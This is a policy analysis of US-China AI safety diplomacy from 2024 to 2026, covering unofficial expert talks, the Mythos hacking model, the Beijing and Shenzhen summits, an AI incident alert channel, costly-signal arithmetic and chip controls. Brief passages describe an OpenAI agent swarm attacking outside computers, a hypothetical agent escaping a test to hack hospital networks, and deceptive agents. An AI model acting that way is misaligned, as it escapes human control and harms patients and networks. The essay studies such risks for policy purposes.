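In Venice that September, they called for governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. At a fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them. These statements are not binding. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers in 2026 came close to crossing the fourth red line, and the signatories had no power to act.

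The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva the year before to discuss AI risks. The meeting took place well before Chinese newspapers accused Anthropic of wanting to shut China out. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders publicly invited Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to discuss cooperation.

The suspicion also came up in these meetings. Geopolitechs, whose author has attended some of them, reports that Chinese participants asked why a country without a federal AI law kept presenting itself as the leader on AI safety. Others said that if Americans were really so frightened, they would restrain their own companies first. The Americans answered that California had an AI safety law and that existing consumer protection rules already applied. They also argued that the effects of an accident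 in the United States would quickly reach China. Some suggested specific measures, such as joint work on biosecurity testing or a built-in switch for shutting down a dangerous system.

The experts could keep talking more easily than the officials could. They could discuss a runaway agent without first settling the dispute over chips, and a failed meeting wouldn't embarrass a president. Most of them also kept their jobs when governments changed. But the Chinese participants are less independent of their government than the Americans are. Fu is a former vice foreign minister, and Chinese academics generally can't hold years of security talks with Americans unless the authorities allow it. Beijing evidently found the contact useful, perhaps because it thought the risks were real or because it wanted to hear what the Americans were thinking.

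Some ideas from these circles do seem to have reached official plans. On 12 May 2026, Xiao Qian, whose center runs the Tsinghua side of the series, proposed technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents, among other things. Six months later, both were on Scott Bessent's list for the official dialogue. She may have influenced the list, though most specialists would also suggest these two things first.

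### Mythos

Official interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and turn many of them into working attacks. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners because most of the flaws Mythos had found had not been fixed. On 24 April a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing.

Geopolitechs argues that Mythos may have done for AI what the Cuban missile crisis did for nuclear weapons, and that it would change American calculations for two reasons. If Washington makes American companies submit such models for review, Chinese companies gain time to catch up unless they face a review too. And if American labs withhold their models while a Chinese lab releases a similar one, criminals will use the Chinese model. Estimates at the time put such a Chinese release perhaps six to twelve months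 away. An American government could therefore want China's help without having become any friendlier towards China.

The author admits to working from fragments, but there is other evidence. After the summit, Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which is the worry a hacking model would raise. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos in an essay on 13 May as an example of how fast the risks were growing. China also had its own reason for alarm, because an American company owned the best tool for breaking into Chinese networks.

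Mythos probably wasn't the only cause of the renewed talks. Trump was going to Beijing anyway, and leaders who meet need something to announce. But the model gave both sides a specific danger to discuss, which the Geneva talks had lacked. The containment reading is a little harder to sustain because the safety concern that helped reopen the talks came from a product of Anthropic, the company Chinese commentators suspect most.

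### The Beijing summit

The summit of 13–15 May launched an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry called the leaders' exchange on AI "constructive" but gave no agenda. A week earlier, when a journalist asked who would lead the Chinese side, the ministry had no information to offer. Bessent, by contrast, counted the AI talks among the three most important results of the trip.

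Chinese experts welcomed the dialogue and mostly wanted it to stay narrow. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao thought a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred specific subjects on which the risks were plainly shared. She was especially worried that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wanted to build on the Lima statement with detailed rules instead. He also wanted to bring in the other nuclear powers. Britain and France had already made the pledge, so Russia would be the important addition.

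These scholars don't speak for the government, but People's Daily, which carries far more official authority, had also named AI safety as a shared challenge just before the summit. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took eighteen weeks to start. At a July briefing, the foreign ministry said only that China was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI, according to Xinhua.

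### September: a dialogue and an alert channel

The first session took place in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led for China and Bessent for the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement of 24 September. The ministry called it the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. They had held earlier AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

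Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, the Associated Press reported in *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and the next day Beijing still hadn't said whether it would accept the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

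It accepted within the week. Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks, Xi said the two countries should each play to their strengths on AI instead of guarding against each other, which was about as close as he came to mentioning containment. Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next round of the dialogue in November.

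The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement did not mention this, and China's foreign ministry later described the term as America's choice. The disagreement is trivial, but it is a bad sign for talks on harder subjects.

China took less than a week to accept a safety alert channel that Washington had proposed, and received no public concession on chips in return. This suggests that its leaders do not see every American safety proposal as a pretext. But even a suspicious government risks little by accepting such a channel, because it decides for itself what to report.

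Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and starts breaking into American hospital networks. American investigators trace the attack to servers in China and have to guess whether the government ordered it. A quick message from Beijing explaining that it was an accident and how to stop the agent could prevent retaliation. But Washington would have reason to doubt the message, because Beijing would send the same one if it had ordered the attack. Beijing would also be telling a rival which Chinese model had failed and how. If it expected the US to use that information in the next round of export controls, it might wait a day or two before sending the message, which could be too late to prevent retaliation.

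In mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier hotlines give some reason to doubt the channel. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined the Pentagon's request for a call.

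### Xie Feng's iron curtain

At the end of September, Xie told Newsweek that Washington should not draw an "iron curtain" around AI. He called AI a possible "new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation" and cited the incident channel as proof (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). He wanted the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes".

Xie had already used the phrase on 17 June, at a US-China Business Council dinner, where he warned against staking out territory in AI, drawing another "iron curtain" or starting an AI version of Star Wars (TMTPost). He was asking American businesspeople to help break down barriers to technology and markets. So the later remark repeated a standing complaint about restrictions, though it looked like a reply to Amodei's essay because it came two weeks afterward. Xie recommended the official dialogue both times.

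In March 2023 Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, mocked American talk of "guardrails" in relations with China as a demand that China not hit back when struck. Three and a half years later, China's ambassador was asking for guardrails himself, though on AI rather than on Chinese behaviour. That difference makes the word easier to accept, but it had been part of the American safety language that Beijing considered a trick.

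### AI at the trade table

Handling AI through the trade consultations has some advantages. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and far outranks the officials who went to Geneva. He and Bessent also meet often, so they can discuss AI without a separate summit.

The drawback of having trade negotiators handle the AI dialogue is that it becomes tied to trade disputes. The same round in New York dealt with tariff cuts and with extending the truce that the two countries had reached in Kuala Lumpur. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may well end too, however dangerous the models are by then. An incident channel is not much use if either side can suspend it during a trade dispute. Chinese negotiators might also start to treat a safety commitment as something to trade for chips, and American negotiators might treat chips as something to trade for magnets, as they did in 2025.

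Expertise is also a concern, because neither the Treasury nor He's trade team tests models. The American government's testers work in the Commerce Department, and China's work in bodies under the industry ministry and the internet regulator. Either side can bring its testers, but the complaint about the Geneva talks was that the wrong people attended.

A suspicious Chinese official would see the arrangement as confirmation that Washington treats AI safety as part of economic competition. It also gives China a better place to complain about chips than a meeting of scientists would. The Americans kept chip controls off the agenda in September, but a vice-premier whose other work involves those controls can't easily ignore them. An American who favours strict controls also has reason to dislike the arrangement, because Bessent might make concessions on chips to get a safety agreement.

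The dialogue may not stay under the trade mechanism. The commerce ministry said that follow-up would take place there, but Xinhua announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits without saying which mechanism it would fall under.

### What happened in November

At a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews). Xie, who also spoke at the dinner, quoted an old communist saying that the future is bright but the road is winding (Phoenix TV, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026; roughly, "Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' in talks with China at Shenzhen APEC").

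The American rule on remote access to chips came out three days before the leaders met. China threatened countermeasures but didn't cancel the meeting or drop AI from it.

Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed on 19 November differ a good deal. In Xinhua's Chinese readout, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is a single sentence that comes after Taiwan, trade, drugs, deportations and telephone fraud. The readout does use the American term when it paraphrases Trump, who wanted more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence".

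The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to war in general. But he described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering "major" operations, and most drone strikes would fall under only the first description. On the same day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules jointly, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. The Chinese readout mentions neither agreement.

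Xi may have agreed and his officials saw no reason to publicise it, or the Americans may have described a friendly remark as a pledge. Treating the military agreement as a Chinese commitment would be unwise until Beijing confirms it.

Neither government seems to have announced that the dialogue round due in November took place. On 24 November, Caixin still said in a picture caption that the next dialogue was set for that month. Bessent may have regarded the Shenzhen meeting as the round, since he had said it would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua didn't call it one in its readout. No joint text on testing or on how the channel works had appeared by early December. The leaders did agree to write an action plan for the whole relationship (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)), and they were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

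### How much the suspicion explains

| Step | What China accepted | What China left out or avoided | Public condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A meeting on AI risks | Serious discussion of frontier AI, by American accounts | None, though it complained about restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Any way of checking | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new government dialogue | A published agenda | None |
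| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A first session and an incident channel | The term "super intelligence" | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | More coordination on AI risks | Any mention of the military pledge or joint rules | None |

The suspicion doesn't explain the timing of the talks well. It was at least as strong in September 2026, when the distillation charges and Amodei's essay were in the news, as it had been in 2024, yet China agreed to more in 2026. The chip controls were in place throughout, so they can't explain why talks stopped and started again.

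Relations between the two governments explain the timing much better. The leaders announced every agreement at one of their own meetings, starting with the California meeting that led to the Geneva talks. AI was a convenient subject when they were getting on and needed results. American reluctance accounts for most of the gap after Geneva. Beijing said in 2024 that it was open to a second round, and in January 2026 Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos for the official talks to resume. The new administration in Washington showed little interest until Mythos. Even at the September summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

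Competition between ministries may have caused some delay, though the evidence is thin. In May, Beijing did not say publicly who would lead the talks, and the job went to the trade negotiators rather than the foreign ministry, which had led in Geneva. In Washington, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick differed over chip restrictions, which Bessent played down after Shenzhen.

The suspicion better explains what the talks contained. China spent much of the Geneva meeting on American restrictions, and everything it has accepted since then leaves it free to decide what to reveal. A government that feared inspectors might be spies would be expected to act this way. But the two countries also had different priorities. Geopolitechs found Chinese participants in the unofficial talks preoccupied with chips, content rules and copyright, while the Americans wanted to discuss agents that deceive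 people. Participants who think loss of control is a distant problem would have little to say about it even if they trusted the other side.

It is also hard to blame China for the modest results when the United States offered so little. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. In an interview after Shenzhen, Bessent praised the military agreement but also said that American labs must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne). As far as the public record shows, Washington has never offered Beijing a limit binding both countries' labs, so nobody knows whether suspicion would have led Beijing to refuse one.

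## What makes a risk-reduction proposal credible to Chinese counterparts

In September 2026, ABC News reported that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society had asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to compute. Chinese officials face a similar question whenever they receive an American safety proposal. They can't observe motives, and a government that fears AI may propose much the same thing as one that wants to hold China back. They can still judge how likely each government would be to make a particular proposal.

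### Costly signals

A *costly signal* is an act that reveals intent because a party with the opposite intent would be unlikely to perform it. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how employers tell good applicants from bad ones, and political scientists later applied it to arms races. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, regardless of what the West did. This was a costly signal because a Soviet leader who planned to invade West Germany would have wanted to keep those tanks.

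A sacrifice isn't enough by itself. Nvidia's lost sales in China, for example, fit either motive.

Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the American government wants to contain China and a 50 per cent chance that it sincerely wants to reduce the danger from AI. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured Chinese officials' beliefs this way.

| American offer | Chance that a containing government makes it | Chance that a sincere government makes it | Belief in containment afterwards |
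|---|---|---|---|
| A slowdown that preserves the American lead | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| A line for reporting AI incidents | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| Safety tests that bind American firms first | 10% | 50% | 17% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. For the slowdown, the calculation is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64

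The slowdown makes the official more suspicious, even if it would make AI safer, because it would greatly benefit a government trying to contain China. The incident line hardly changes the official's suspicion, since either government would readily set one up. The tests have the largest effect, and they make the official less suspicious. A sincere government might manage to offer them only half the time, because Congress or the companies could object, but a government that wanted to hold China back would rarely burden its own companies first.

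The starting belief matters a great deal. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that the aim is containment would still be 64 per cent sure after seeing the tests. Many of the technologists whom Zhang described probably start near 90 per cent when an offer comes from Anthropic. Later actions can also revive suspicion. If the undecided official's suspicion falls to 17 per cent and Washington then issues a chip rule that looks as hostile as the slowdown did, it rises to 26 per cent.

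The example is too simple because it treats sincerity and containment as alternatives. Hu Xijin thought that Amodei wanted both to reduce the risk and to cage Chinese AI. Tests of American models would show Hu that the fear was real, but he could still believe that Amodei wanted to contain Chinese AI. Costly signals are therefore a good answer to the pretext claim, but only the terms of an agreement can answer the lock-in claim.

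### Restraint without trust

Even a less suspicious official has to decide whether restraint is safe. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post went viral, described this problem when he wrote that if he slacked off, other companies would still develop their models, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", in Zhang's translation.

Game theorists call a situation like this a stag hunt, in which both sides do best if they cooperate, but a side that cooperates alone does worse than if it hadn't cooperated. Babic and Wong (2026), two academics at the University of Hong Kong, call the "AI race" a misnomer and criticise Amodei for promoting a story of an arms race abroad while emphasising safety at home. But the situation isn't a stag hunt if American leaders would rather win than cooperate, and some of Trump's statements suggest that they would.

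To see how much trust China would need, suppose, again with invented numbers, that restraint by both countries is worth 10 points to China, racing is worth 6 whatever the Americans do, and holding back while the Americans cheat is worth nothing. If a sincere American government would keep its word and an insincere one would cheat, China should accept restraint when it is at least 60 per cent sure that the Americans are sincere. It is only 53 per cent sure after the incident line, but 83 per cent sure after the tests that bind American firms first.

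If inspections were good enough to catch cheating early, China could resume its own work and still collect 4 points. The required confidence would drop to one third, so an official who started at 50 per cent could accept restraint without any signal. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) proposes a pact on this principle, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes in place of trust. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) makes the more modest argument to Americans that safety talks can serve their national security even if they don't trust China, share frontier models with it or slow down.

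### Designing an offer

Officials worried about lock-in will want to know who has to slow down and by how much. Amodei's September plan would do little to reassure them, because it would widen the American lead. The mutual deal that Salib and Simon Goldstein propose would divide the burden more fairly, but their threat to throttle Chinese AI would look like containment until Washington dropped it. A promise to lift named restrictions on the day China signs would be a credible signal, because a government seeking containment would want to keep them.

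Washington could also go first, and it already restricts American models to some extent. *How the US and China can step back from the battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system in which officials decide which models American companies may release to everyone, which they may sell only to approved users and which they may not release at all. A government trying to contain China might well do the same, because officials run the system through export controls and it can keep the strongest models out of Chinese hands. The system may therefore not resemble the tests in the table, even though it costs American companies sales.

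The White House accord of September 2026 is a clearer signal because it contained no requests of China, though it is voluntary. The law Amodei proposed in November would come closest to meeting the tests in the example if Congress passed it.

Inspections raise the old Chinese fear of spying, so a good check should reveal very little beyond the fact it is meant to verify. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another photograph their territory from unarmed planes. The planes could carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The country being photographed could inspect the plane before the flight or insist on supplying its own plane.

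The equivalent for AI would be a device or procedure that confirms how much compute a company used to train a model without revealing the training data or the weights. Amodei's call for strict verification of any deal with Beijing depends on something like this, but the technology is still immature and would have to withstand deliberate tampering. Inspectors visiting a data centre could learn about its security systems, and a partner who helped design the check could build in a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying people who find flaws in it.

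If both countries design a check, each has more reason to believe the result. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped the two governments agree on how to verify limits on testing. The incident channel of 2026 was less jointly designed, since Washington proposed it and Beijing accepted. Unofficial work is more balanced. In March 2026 researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met scholars at Fudan University to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers.

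A proposal is also more credible if China helped found the forum where it is discussed. The two governments founded the US-China dialogue together, but the network of testing institutes started with ten members that did not include China. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest holding technical talks in an existing standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, and limiting them to the safety of commercial products.

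But Washington will distrust a forum that China dominates. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese companies and agencies have pushed through standards that suit them at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and that China can then use world trade rules to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies. They regard such abuse as the exception.

China's experience after 1999 also gives it reason to ask how much of a deal would survive the next US president. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia left a year later. After the reversals over Nvidia's H20 chip, chip licences look like an especially unreliable reward.

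Sharing technical knowledge can make a proposal more credible because the knowledge is hard to take back. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that keep anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. No later president could withdraw that knowledge. An American offer to publish a method for catching runaway AI agents would have the same advantage.

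A pledge can also last because neither side wants to break it. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Biden and Xi negotiated the timing and setting of their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but not each other's compliance, because each already thought the policy wise. That makes the pledge durable, but China can't learn much about American motives from a promise the US already wanted to keep.

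### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall and 21 co-authors asked which kinds of technical safety work two rival countries could share. They took four areas that others had proposed and, without running experiments, considered four dangers in each: joint work could advance the most capable models everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let the rival do damage, for instance by planting a hidden weakness.

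| Area | Main danger of working together | A topic that avoids much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Inspectors learn about hardware and security | Confirming how much compute a company used |
| Shared protocols | Governments bend the rules to their own advantage | A common definition of an AI incident |
| Shared infrastructure | A partner uses the computers or tools to build stronger models | Software for running safety tests |
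| Evaluations of models | Testers reveal how to draw out dangerous abilities | Testing for false or biased answers |

The 22 researchers judged verification and protocols the easier areas, although they didn't advise against the other two. None gave an affiliation with a Chinese institution, so the ratings reflect the dangers Western researchers foresee. A Chinese team that remembered the test-ban talks might rate inspections as riskier.

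The document comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues, which draws on 430 passages from 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, all collected in April 2024, shows where China and the United States already agreed. Agreement was strong on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how a system works, on using AI to make AI safer, and on consulting companies and outside experts.

Agreement between American and Chinese documents on dangerous abilities was only moderate. American documents addressed how much a model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. A test by a Chinese government think tank put hazardous chemicals under "content security", together with gambling and pornography. One version of a 2024 Chinese standard mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft omitted them.

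Even before the quarrels of 2025 and 2026, the two countries' documents showed only weak agreement on "input controls", the category for limits on access to data and computing power, which includes the subject of Lee's question.

The study recommended that governments discuss which dangerous abilities to test for and how to keep models away from criminals and terrorists. It left watermarks for AI-generated content to industry groups, and compute thresholds to unofficial dialogues. The study's main weakness is its age. Its American material relied heavily on Biden's AI order, which Trump has revoked, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch. Chinese officials have also become more openly worried about losing control of AI since 2024.

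RAND's 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* is more cautious about technical work, because many safety methods also make models more useful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it more honest, or more loyal to the Communist Party. A test of hacking ability can also be used to train models to hack. RAND therefore prefers topics such as red lines, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute.

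According to RAND, the American offer to share weapons-safety technology with Moscow in the 1960s worked partly because experts from the two countries already knew each other. The United States had no such contacts when it considered sharing the technology with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that safer weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to launch. RAND recommends building relationships with Chinese experts now, in case Washington needs them later.

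It also argues that Americans can learn from China. All three Chinese AI regulations then in force required companies to report incidents in some form, while American policymakers were still working out how such a system should operate. Asking China for advice on this would require almost nothing of the United States and would give China a part in writing the rules.

RAND and Bucknall's group agree on protocols and incident reporting. They disagree somewhat about verification, which is technical but needn't make anyone's models stronger. But discussing the topics safest for Washington is only weak evidence of good faith, because a government trying to contain China would also gladly discuss the definition of an incident or set up an incident line.

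Such talks can still be useful. In ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Samm Sacks said Trump and Xi didn't need a formal agreement and only had to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI threatens both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation was growing.

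### Chips and safety talks

American specialists disagree about whether to separate the chip controls from safety talks, trade them for safety commitments, or tighten them first.

Those who want to keep AI safety talks separate from negotiations over chips and tariffs fear that bargaining would corrupt them. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote that governments shouldn't trade chip access or tariff truces for promises about cross-border risks. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that Washington should reject any deal that loosens chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures, as it had in 2024. If Beijing got chips in exchange for safety measures, it would have a reason to withhold cooperation the next time it wanted something.

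Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider trading away the export controls. In an interview with The Wire China, he called them "an act of aggression" and said that they hadn't stopped China from building powerful AI, so Washington shouldn't treat them as untouchable. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also says that restricting hardware won't by itself stop China from developing advanced AI. If so, Washington would lose little by giving up the controls, but Beijing would have little reason to make concessions to get them removed. The H200s that piled up in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing already places little value on some American chips.

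Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, wants to tighten them. According to the news site Domino Theory, he told Politico that a large lead would let the United States write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. He thinks China sees American interest in talks as a chance to extract concessions. Anthropic supports tighter controls because it thinks a close race would make companies and governments careless. Bessent has said the United States needs to stay ahead for the talks to work, but hasn't said how much of that lead should come from the controls.

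Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, replied that Anthropic hadn't explained how deeper safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage. He thought publicly describing Chinese progress as the result of theft and loopholes would make those talks harder. McGuire's plan has the same problem, but worse, because it involves writing rules in Washington and then pressing China to accept them, which is what Chinese scholars of discourse power expect.

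How far the two governments can keep risk reduction separate from chip controls depends on what they are discussing. They set up the incident channel while the controls were in force, and they could probably share advice on preventing biological attacks in the same way. But if they negotiate a cap on the compute each country may use for training, they have to decide how much China may have, and they can't do that without discussing chips. Tightening the controls during such a negotiation would change the amounts being negotiated.

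If China's own chips continue to improve, a promise to lift the export controls will be worth less each year. Americans who favour such a trade therefore have reason to attempt it early. Those who favour tighter controls can cite the same trend as a reason to act while the controls still have an effect.

### Objections

Many American critics expect Beijing to accept concessions and give nothing back. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the United States had offered the H200 for little in return, to a government that didn't even want it. This is a good argument against giving away chips and hoping for gratitude, but a weaker one against testing American models first, because the tests would protect Americans even if China never responded. China would gain only as much time to catch up as the tests took.

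A government can also make the first step conditional. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. He could have reversed the decision at any time. Within two months Moscow had agreed to a treaty, but Beijing called the treaty a fraud, so an offer may alarm one rival even if it reassures another.

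The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk but sign nothing binding. It cites two past treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, but Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely after the other navies had planned around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran one of the largest programmes ever. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be open to both kinds of cheating, because nothing about a model is as easy to measure as a ship's tonnage.

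The biological weapons treaty is a serious warning, since it had no inspections and AI models are also easy to hide. The naval case is more complicated because the treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five it allowed Britain or the United States, and many Japanese officers resented the lower rank. American negotiators could also learn from this that a country that feels locked into an inferior position has a reason to leave a treaty once it is strong enough.

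Chinese suspicion may also be partly a bargaining position. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports the charge that Beijing has long concealed its intentions in arms control and military talks, and would use AI talks as cover for attacking the chip controls. It concedes that this may be true, but answers that China has paid more attention to AI risks since 2024 and that the two governments have reached limited agreements before.

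Costly signals won't win over a negotiator who only pretends to be suspicious, because there is no belief to change. But a fair offer would still be useful. If Washington accepted equal limits and checks that revealed no secrets, and Beijing refused anyway, Beijing's complaint about unequal terms would be much harder to believe. Other governments would notice, including the developing countries whose support China wants.

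RAND's worry that sharing safety methods could make Chinese models stronger is reasonable. The reply that Chinese researchers will discover the same things anyway is only partly convincing, because a few months' delay could matter if AI begins to improve itself quickly. But keeping safety methods secret is also dangerous. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Americans would be safer if it refused these requests more often, and doing so wouldn't give it new capabilities.

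MacCarthy and Schonander also want the two governments to share their best methods for testing whether models can help someone make biological or chemical weapons. This is riskier than they suggest. Bucknall and colleagues identify methods for drawing out dangerous abilities as some of the most sensitive knowledge a tester has. The governments could more safely agree on which abilities to test for and which results should stop a release, and let each country write its own test questions.

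Chinese proposals have to persuade Washington as well. Wong and Fedasiuk call Beijing's AI diplomacy an "offensive", citing, among other examples, a Chinese vice minister promoting UN-led rules in New York and two Chinese experts speaking by video at Senator Bernie Sanders's event on Capitol Hill. An American official could use the same arithmetic as the Chinese official in the example, because China would praise the UN, found an organisation in Shanghai and send scholars to talk about safety whether it wanted influence or was afraid of AI.

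Most of the hopeful signs that MIRI collected are declarations, plans and new institutions. China's testing and registration rules impose costs on Chinese companies, but a government that cared only about censorship would impose many of the same rules.

Beijing could be more convincing if it confirmed the pledge on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen, or sent engineers who test models to the next round of the dialogue. Stopping a Chinese company from releasing the weights of a model that failed a hacking test would be stronger evidence, provided Beijing published the result. Beijing would be most persuasive if it reported a serious failure at a Chinese laboratory through the incident channel before the Americans discovered it, because a government that had set up the channel for show would keep quiet.
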